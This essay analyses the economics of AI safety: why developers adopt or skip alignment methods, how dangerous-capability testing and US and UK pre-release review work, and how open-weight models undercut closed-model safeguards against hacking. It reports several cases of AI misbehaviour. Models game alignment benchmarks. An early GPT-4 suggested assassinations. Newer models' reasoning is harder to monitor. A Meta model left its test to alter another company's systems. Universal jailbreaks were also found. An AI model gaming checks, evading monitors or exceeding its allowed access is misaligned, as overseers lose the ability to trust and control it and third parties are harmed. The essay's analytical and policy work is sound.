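Developers needed little persuasion to adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most successful alignment method so far. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they preferred. Researchers developed the technique partly to get AI systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a predecessor more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the technique for ChatGPT later that year, and other chatbot developers adopted it. They would have wanted it even if they had cared nothing about safety, because it made their products better.

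Even with this technique, a developer can adopt the useful part without the protective part. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only later to be harmless. A tester who used the early version found that it tried to satisfy every request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field, and named them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but a careless company could have stopped there and still had a helpful product.

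Suppose that a method makes a developer's products worth u more to it, reduces its own expected losses from accidents by s, and costs k to use. A developer that considers only its own interests will use the method if

u + s > k

Training on human feedback made models much more useful, which gave developers a commercial reason to adopt it. When a safety method adds cost without making the model more useful, adoption depends on how much the developer itself gains from the added safety. That gain is much smaller than the benefit to society, because most of the losses in a catastrophe fall on other people. A legal duty to use the method would change the developer's incentives.

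Many precautions are of this kind, such as monitoring AI agents inside the company or training more slowly. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Better research and more sharing won't help if a company doesn't use the safeguards it already has.

Developers do sometimes accept slower progress for the sake of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down their reinforcement learning for this reason after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). But both companies are prominent and acted after failures had become public, so a less visible developer might not do the same. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, doubts that Anthropic's example will have much effect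 on rivals unless the companies trust and communicate with each other (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*). This is one person's opinion, but it conflicts with Amodei's account of a race to the top.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company has adopted a method properly. Cotra points out that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have just taught the models to game them. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like the test improved the score much more than it improved behaviour elsewhere, so this could happen even without bad intentions. A company that wants to look safe could choose that kind of training, and customers would struggle to distinguish it from a company that had done more thorough work.

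An alignment method can even make things worse if it makes a system just safe enough for its developer to release. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer 10 and benefit nobody else, while a disaster would cost the developer 50 and everyone else 950. The developer will release it if the chance of disaster is below 20%, but society gains only if the chance is below 1%. At 30%, the developer doesn't release it. If an alignment method then reduces the chance to 10%, the developer does, and the expected loss to everyone else rises from 0 to 95. If the developer had been going to release the system anyway, the method would be purely beneficial.

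Guest and colleagues also note that a system aligned with a malicious developer would be better at carrying out that developer's plans. Aligning a system with its developer can't remove the danger that the developer will misuse it.

### Several teams, or several versions of one bet

Even if one discovery is enough, it is useful for several laboratories to work on the same problem. Nobody knows in advance which approach to alignment will succeed, so each extra team is another chance of success. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought that most language models were already pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

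Suppose three teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding a method that works. The chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 48.8%. The second team adds 16 percentage points to the first team's 20, and the third adds another 12.8.

The figure is lower if the approaches tend to fail together. Say all three depend on the same assumption about how AI systems learn, which has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others. If it is false, they all fail. Each team still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

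0.4 × (1 − 0.5³) = 35%

The chance can't rise above 40%, no matter how many teams join them. If the approaches are so similar that they all succeed or all fail, three teams have the same 20% chance as one.

Funding an unlikely idea can therefore be better than funding another version of a promising one. In this example, a fourth team that relied on the same assumption would raise the overall chance of success from 35% to 37.5%. A team with an unrelated approach and only a 10% chance of success would raise it to 41.5%.

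There is reason to think that current approaches tend to fail together. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, calls attempts to shape what models learn from training "very correlated with one another". Sufficiently capable models might learn to do whatever earns a reward, however developers train them, and then all of these attempts would fail. Christiano expects methods of monitoring and controlling AI to be highly correlated too, because they depend on people recognising malicious behaviour. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and Lindsey reports a possible early sign of a shared weakness in this method. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

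Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano runs, is working on a different approach, which is to explain in detail why a neural network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict how it will behave in new situations, and train it accordingly. Christiano gives this about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. These estimates are guesses, and the post they come from also advertises jobs at the organisation, but the argument for an approach unrelated to existing methods doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

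If every developer copies the most successful method available, they all benefit if it works, but they also rely on the same assumption and are all exposed if it is wrong. Some developers or independent laboratories should therefore keep working on alternatives even after a clear favourite emerges.

### From discovery to use

Discovering an alignment method is close to a best-shot good, because one team's success can be enough, copying is usually cheap, and a careless developer doesn't stop anyone else from making the discovery. But each developer decides separately whether to use the method, and has to adapt it to its own models and pay for it. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle on broadly superhuman AI, and that AI takes over anyway because developers didn't implement them well enough.

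How much one reluctant developer matters then depends on what happens when its systems fail. Take the earlier group of five under the independent-failure rule, but suppose that each developer starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster and that a new method would reduce this to 1%. If nobody uses the method, the chance of at least one disaster is 41%. If four developers use it, the chance falls to 13.5%, as in the earlier example, so the discovery prevents most of the risk even though one developer ignores it. The first developer to adopt the method lowers the chance by about 6 percentage points and the last by almost 9. Persuading the last developer therefore reduces the risk more than persuading any of the others, but only if someone has already discovered the method.

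## Dangerous-capability evaluation: who tests and who benefits

A developer that copies a rival's alignment method still has to find out what its own model can do, usually by running a dangerous-capability evaluation. No single aggregation rule fits evaluation as a whole, because designing a test, running it on every capable model and warning people about the results each benefit others in a different way.

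### The test, the coverage and the warning

Designing a good test takes expert work, but anyone can reuse a published one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, used it in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of an open-weight model from a Chinese company. CAISI adapted ExploitBench to run on Inspect, a testing program from Britain's AI Security Institute, and ran it on models from three companies. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety non-profits worldwide have adopted the British institute's tools. A developer that has never designed a test could use these tests and tools, so test design is close to a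 best-shot good.

Published tests become less reliable over time, however, because models may have seen the answers during training. CAISI therefore keeps some of its tests private. GLM-5.2 scored 6 percentage points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public test of fixing software bugs, and 36 points below it on a private programming test. The two tests measure different skills, so leaked answers may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is still a good reason not to rely on public tests alone. A private test stays useful for longer, but other developers cannot use it.

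Running a test protects far fewer people than designing one. A result for one company's model doesn't establish what another company's model can do, so somebody has to test each model that might plausibly have the dangerous ability. If even one of these goes untested, nobody can guarantee that every model in use lacks the ability. As a guarantee, then, test coverage is a weakest-link good.

Testing nine models out of ten is still very useful. Suppose each of the ten has an independent 10% chance of having a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, and that a test would always reveal it. Without any tests, there is a 65% chance that at least one model has such an ability. After nine models are tested, the chance that one remains unnoticed falls to 10%. The independent-failure rule therefore describes the amount of unnoticed danger better than the minimum does.

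The results can also help people who have never used the tested model. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. An alarming result for a leading closed model therefore gives everyone several months' notice that a model with similar abilities may become available to download. If the tester publishes the result, this warning is a best-shot good, because one good test of the most capable model can provide it.

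One model's test results give only an approximate warning about others of similar general ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from December 2025, but similar in cyberattack ability to one from February 2026. An estimate of its hacking skills based on its general ability would have been about two months behind. A reassuring result is also less useful to other developers than an alarming one. If one model can write a working attack, others of similar ability probably can too, but a rival's model trained on different data may succeed even where the tested model fails.

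### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation leads to a decision in five steps, and a careless developer can fail at any of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares how twelve companies promise to handle these steps.

The developer begins with a threat model, a plausible route from its AI model to severe harm. In one common example, a person with basic scientific training uses the model to make a known biological weapon. METR found that companies most often included the threats of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a developer leaves a threat out, none of the later steps will detect it. According to METR's summary, the policy of Cohere, a language model developer, covers malware but not biological weapons. That might be reasonable for a model with little knowledge of biology, but somebody would have to check that the model's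 knowledge is that limited.

Next, the developer needs tasks that someone carrying out the threat would have to do. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score depends on how far the attack gets, from crashing the program to running code the model chooses. A careless developer might test only what its customers want to buy. Z.ai published results for GLM-5.2's coding ability but none for cyberattacks, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. It may have tested these privately, but nobody else can learn from unpublished results.

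The developer then has to make a real effort to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, which mostly told the model how to lay out its answer. To measure American models' abilities, CAISI used versions without the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests, since a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the task. Only seven of the twelve policies include a commitment to elicitation. It is probably the easiest step to skimp on, because a low score looks the same whether the model is weak or the tester didn't try.

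A score means little without a threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protection. Nine policies have one. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known threat. The fixed date is important because a developer that compared its model with the latest rival chatbots could keep concluding that it added very little, even as all of them became more dangerous.

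Finally, somebody has to act when the model crosses the threshold, for example by adding safeguards, protecting the weights from theft or cancelling the release. Nine policies include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Nine also state when or how often the company will run its tests, which matters because a test can prevent a release only if it is run beforehand. These figures count written promises, which a company can break or keep badly.

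Thorough work at one step doesn't make up for failure at another. A developer with an independent 90% chance of doing each of five steps properly has only a 59% chance of doing them all properly. Developers also have an incentive to test carelessly. Suppose two developers have identical models, and both have promised expensive safeguards if their model completes half of the test tasks. If one tests carelessly and gets 45%, while the other tests carefully and gets 55%, only the careful developer has to pay for the safeguards.

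### Testing somebody else's model

If a developer won't evaluate its model for dangerous capabilities, outsiders can do most of the evaluation. They can choose the threat and the tasks, make a proper effort to draw out the model's abilities, and decide what result should cause alarm. Whether they can do it in time depends mainly on whether the weights are public.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own cloud servers, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. Z.ai had released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed the assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July. That is quick for a study covering cyberattacks, biology, programming and resistance to hijacking, but anyone could have downloaded the model in the meantime.

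Outsiders can pay for access to a closed model after its release, but they have to get past the developer's filters. A poor result could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the filters worked. To test the model's full ability, or to test it at all before release, outsiders need the developer's permission or a legal power to demand access.

Britain's institute tests the most advanced models, with their developers' permission, for dangerous abilities and the risk of misuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, but they point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model.

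This arrangement proved fragile in autumn 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The American government reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). So a government, and not only a careless developer, can cause a gap in outside testing.

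### What the United States reviews before release

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results.

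In June 2026 President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) set up a different process, centred on the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials develop a classified test of cyberattack ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

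The White House finished the detailed framework by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests are voluntary and assess how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A developer could complete these tests without the government checking whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Some critics doubt that the process is really voluntary. MacCarthy, a Georgetown University academic, thinks that companies face an implicit threat of export controls if they refuse, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also calls the framework voluntary in name only. The government has already acted against a closed model. In June it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, taking the last of the five steps without the other four. The Brennan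 Center (2026) called the episode chaotic, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because officials had used no formal test or agreed threshold.

This kind of pressure may persuade American companies to take part, but it doesn't improve the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using independent, federally funded research centres as assessors. Secrecy also makes the results less useful to everyone else. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a developer that doesn't receive them can't copy the tests or learn from the warnings.

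### Does the review cover open-weight models?

The executive order makes no distinction between open and closed models, but the framework reportedly does. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can submit closed models for review, while open models fall outside the framework, which states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The White House hasn't published the text, and in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as an open question. On the available evidence, US pre-release review leaves out open-weight models, though a rule against restricting models after release wouldn't necessarily prevent officials from testing them beforehand.

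MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses an example from Meta to argue against excluding open-weight models from the review. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in giving the newer model less scrutiny just because anyone will be able to download it.

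A capability test measures what a model could do without its safeguards, so it is useful even if users can remove them. It is especially valuable before an open-weight model's weights are public, when the developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data or decide not to publish. Critics usually object that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because users can sometimes strip out its safeguards within minutes, but this objection applies only to testing the safeguards themselves. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can remove safeguards from closed models too and that this is no reason to leave them out in the first place.

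Including open-weight models would still not cover every developer. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to seek the American government's favour. MacCarthy would make compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling in the American market, but accepts that regulating foreign companies and servers beyond the reach of American law would require international cooperation, especially with China.

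### What a late test cannot do

Once an outside tester finds that a downloadable model is dangerous, governments can order websites to remove it and cloud companies to stop running it. MacCarthy is probably right that such orders would put off many ordinary users, but they wouldn't delete the copies people already have. Testing after release therefore mainly helps defenders work out what to prepare for, such as which software to patch first.

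Suppose defenders need 60 days after a public warning to protect the systems at risk. If outsiders publish their results 31 days after a model's release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, the systems are exposed for 91 days. Outsiders working from public weights could at best reduce this to 60 days, by publishing on the day of release. A developer could reduce it to zero by testing the model and issuing the warning 60 days before release. For biological weapons, the exposure could be much longer, because developing a vaccine and giving it to enough people usually takes far longer than patching software.

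Testing the leading models early can make up for much of this delay. If a closed model reaches the same ability four months before the open-weight one, and its tester publishes the result promptly, defenders have twice the time they need in this example. Even if the open-weight developer never tests anything, its rivals' tests can give the world time to prepare. This works only while the developer that skips testing is behind its rivals. If it has the most capable model, there is no earlier model to learn from, and the first warning may be an outside test after release or an attack.

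## Deployment safeguards and the attacker's choice of model

The claim that the least careful developer sets the risk looks most convincing for misuse, since an attacker can try another model if one refuses. But the claim should cover only models that can do what the attacker needs, because a poorly guarded model is otherwise no use to them.

### The most capable model that will help

Give each model a capability c at some harmful task and safeguards of strength g, where g is the skill an attacker needs to get past them. An attacker with skill a can use any model whose g is no higher than a, and will pick the most capable of these. The danger from that attacker is then

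the largest cᵢ among all models with gᵢ ≤ a

Call this the attacker's-choice rule. If every model were equally capable, it would make safeguards a weakest-link good, because any model would do and only the lowest g would matter. When models differ in capability, the lowest g may belong to a model that no attacker would want. Take four invented models:

| Model | Capability | Skill needed to get past its safeguards |
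|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 3 |
| Birch | 75 | 6 |
| Cedar | 55 | 1 |
| Elm | 20 | 0 |

An attacker with skill 4 can get past the safeguards of Alder, Cedar and Elm, and picks Alder, the most dangerous of the three, so the danger is 90. Elm's developer is the least careful of the four, but even perfect safeguards on Elm would leave the danger at 90. If Alder's developer, the leader, raises its safeguards to 7, the attacker has to fall back on Cedar and the danger drops to 55, even though Cedar and Elm are still available with much weaker safeguards.

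Strengthening Alder's safeguards further would not reduce the danger from this attacker; only Cedar's developer could do that. But an attacker with skill 8 can still use Alder, and Alder's developer could force that attacker down to Birch by raising its safeguards to 9. Which developer is the weak spot therefore depends on the attacker.

The effect of Alder's safeguards also depends on how much capability the attack needs. An attack that needs a capability of 50 can go ahead with Cedar whatever Alder's developer does, and no model is capable enough for one that needs 95. Against the attacker with skill 4, Alder's stronger safeguards stop only attacks that need more than 55 and no more than 90. If Cedar's developer released a new version with a capability of 85, Alder's safeguards would stop only attacks that need more than 85 and no more than 90. So the value of a leading model's safeguards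 depends on how far behind it the best poorly guarded model is.

### Testing GLM-5.2

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a good test of the rule because CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. If any downloadable model then made the safeguards on closed models pointless, it was probably this one.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its estimate of the 4-to-7-month lag in hacking ability on two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical job who knew little about security, and the hardest called for ten or more years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best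 closed models from four months earlier.

AISI also tested whether models could plan and carry out a whole attack on simulated networks on their own. One network imitates a company with about 20 computers, and the full attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from only a few such networks. The result also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag is probably slightly shorter.

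Other tests point to a similar gap, though its size depends on the task. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 70% for GPT-5.5. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Claude Opus 4.6 but less reliable. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it level with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. The leading developers' safeguards may therefore have offered very little protection against an attacker who only needs to find a flaw.

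CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's own safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a software attack over as many as 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and in more detail, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct.

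According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 attempted every offensive hacking and dual-use biology task that the safety non-profit SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it. GLM-5.2's compliance seems to contradict the results of CAISI's 30 requests, but it fits those of the software attacks. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 reacts less to dangerous work than to openly stated bad intentions, which a sensible attacker has no reason to reveal.

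Better refusals would have given only limited protection. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, so its results are a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the model.

Closed models rely heavily on safeguards that can't be permanently attached to a downloadable model. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which tested models on hacking tasks useful for both attack and defence, counted refusals by the models separately from blocks by the companies running them. For the closed models, company filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 5,586 of 5,614 refusals, or 99.5%. The three open-weight models had the highest threat scores, from 59.3% to 63.6%, even though some of the closed models were very capable. Company filters don't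 always act early. Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before a filter stopped it, which might leave an attacker with useful partial work, while almost all of GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate.

GLM-5.2 was therefore in much the same position as Cedar. Its developer's weak safeguards mattered because the model was capable enough to be useful to attackers, and because the safeguards on better closed models still kept attackers from using some of those models' capabilities.

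### How far behind are open-weight models now?

The lag has shrunk since 2024, when the research group Epoch AI estimated it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The trend within 2026 is less clear. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American leaders, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025.

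Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Models may have seen the answers to public tests, so private tests are probably the better guide to misuse.

The shortest recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first matching the open-weight model's score on a general index and the open-weight model's weights becoming public. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, compared with 95 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared, so figures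 from release day understate the lag for most of the year. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro looks even closer to the frontier on some measures and further away on others. When Moonshot launched it in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 53. But the Chinese journalist 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that it came first among open-weight models and only 13th overall in a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents.

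None of these figures measures hacking, where the lag appears to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability, but closed models had reached the same level 6 to 7 months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score may be an especially misleading guide to its hacking ability, because Moonshot reduced that ability before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

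The earlier Kimi K3 showed a similar gap when the British and American institutes tested it together in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20.

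In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* counters that the Kimi K3 result suggests the threat may be smaller than such warnings imply. Brockman has a commercial interest in doubts about open-weight rivals. Still, the result doesn't settle the matter, because Kimi K3 was a clear improvement on a model only a month older. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable than earlier open-weight models on long attacks.

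As in CAISI's earlier tests, the American closed models ran without the filters that their companies apply to the public versions. An attacker therefore couldn't normally use the versions that succeeded on 20 flaws, while anyone could download Kimi K3, which succeeded on none. If the leading companies' safeguards worked, this difference roughly measures the capability they kept from attackers in July.

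### When would a rival's model make safeguards useless?

Suppose the lag disappeared, and a poorly guarded model were exactly as capable as the leader's. It would be tempting to conclude that the leader might as well drop its own safeguards, and several companies' policies allow for something like this. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), set out three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same:

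- Attackers know about the rival's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues call the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They wrote in October 2025, before GLM-5.2, and evidence since then strengthens the case for the first two, at least for hacking.

Professional hackers have very likely heard of the leading open-weight models. Axios reported discussion of GLM-5.2 on hacker forums within days of its release. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Government assessments may spread the word further, since attackers can learn which model to try from warnings meant for defenders. Awareness is less certain in biology, where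 there are fewer public comparisons, and among non-experts. Williams and colleagues point out that a non-expert might use the best-known model even if a less famous one would help more.

Switching to an open-weight model is easier for some attackers than for others. Price is not an obstacle, since AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the older Claude models that GLM-5.2 matched. An attacker who runs a model privately also escapes the monitoring and account bans that a closed developer can use. But the largest models need far more memory than a home computer's graphics card has. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed.

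Attackers without that equipment can pay a hosting company to run the model, and the host can add its own filters. In *CyberDualEval*, all ten refusals recorded for the open-weight model MiMo V2.6 Pro came from its host's filter. Closed models had thousands of refusals, so hosting doesn't seem to be much of a barrier yet, though hosts could make it one without the developer's involvement. Switching models is probably easy for an organised criminal group or a government, but it may be hard enough to matter for a lone amateur.

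The third condition is the least plausible. Two models may be good at different parts of an attack, so an attacker who can use both may achieve more than with either one. Suppose an attack has two stages. One model succeeds at the first stage 80% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, while the other has the opposite strengths. Either model alone completes the attack 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Using each model for its stronger stage raises this to 64% (0.8 × 0.8). A developer that drops its safeguards because a rival's model is just as dangerous could make the attack four times as likely to succeed. The effect would be much smaller if the models had the same strengths, as models trained on similar data often do.

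The first two conditions can also hold for some attackers and fail for others. Imagine 100 people who would misuse a model if they could. If 60 of them know about an equally capable rival model without safeguards, and 70% of those can manage to use it, 42 will switch. The leader's safeguards still stop the other 58. But these may be the less dangerous ones, because someone able to carry out a major attack is more likely to know about the alternatives and be able to run them. A leader can't justify expensive safeguards against a well-funded government agency by pointing to amateurs who don't know about the alternatives.

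All three conditions also depend on the rival's model being as capable as the leader's. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it is usually less capable at hacking, and for the most skilled attackers this difference probably matters more than ignorance or inconvenience.

### Time for defenders to prepare

If safeguards on the leading models work, attackers have to wait for a poorly guarded model to catch up before they get each new ability, which they would otherwise have on the day of release. AISI describes this interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same help.

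The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new ability puts many systems at risk. The table shows the share still at risk when attackers gain that ability, both for defenders who fix half of the remaining systems every month and for defenders who take six months to fix half.

| Delay | Half fixed every month | Half fixed every six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
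| 2 months | 25% | 79% |
| 4 months | 6% | 63% |
| 7 months | 1% | 45% |

For fast defenders, a four-month delay removes almost all the danger, and cutting it to two months quadruples the number of systems at risk. Slow defenders are badly exposed in every case, and would gain more from help with repairs than from another month or two of delay.

The leaders' safeguards can be useful each time a new ability appears, even if they only ever delay attackers until an open-weight model catches up. But the danger can grow even if the lag stays the same, because the next ability to spread may be much greater. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that the lag it has measured can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce those jumps.

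Safeguards can fail to delay attackers much even before any open-weight model catches up, because some attacks may not need AI. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* points out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that the most advanced models find. For attackers with that much expertise, safeguards on AI mainly limit the speed and scale of the work.

The leaders' safeguards may also fail. When the safety non-profit Far.ai tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, from xAI, it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, The Next Web reports. These are prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects. Unlike the developer of a model that people have downloaded, the developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak after learning of it, but attackers can use the jailbreak until then.

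Safeguards come closest to being a weakest-link good when the leading models are equally capable. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had the same score on the general index in October. If three models like these are also equally good at hacking, an attacker needs to get past the safeguards on only one of them. One careless company could then end the delay that safeguards provide for everyone, even if the other two have strong safeguards. The same carelessness at a company two years behind would hardly matter.

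### Do open weights help defenders more?

AISI lists several benefits of open weights for people who aren't attackers. An organisation can run the model without sending data to an outside company, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Safety researchers can study its inner workings. During the breach by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. He has a point, since defenders can share a patch or a way of detecting an attack, much as alignment researchers can share a method.

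Filters on closed models strengthen his case. In *CyberDualEval*, the three open-weight models scored highest on both safe usefulness and threat when each model had two attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 was the least likely to help when it should have, and only its high capability made up for this. A defender may therefore get more from a slightly weaker model that answers than from a stronger one that refuses. A security researcher told Axios that restrictions on the best American systems could also leave defenders less able to anticipate what is coming.

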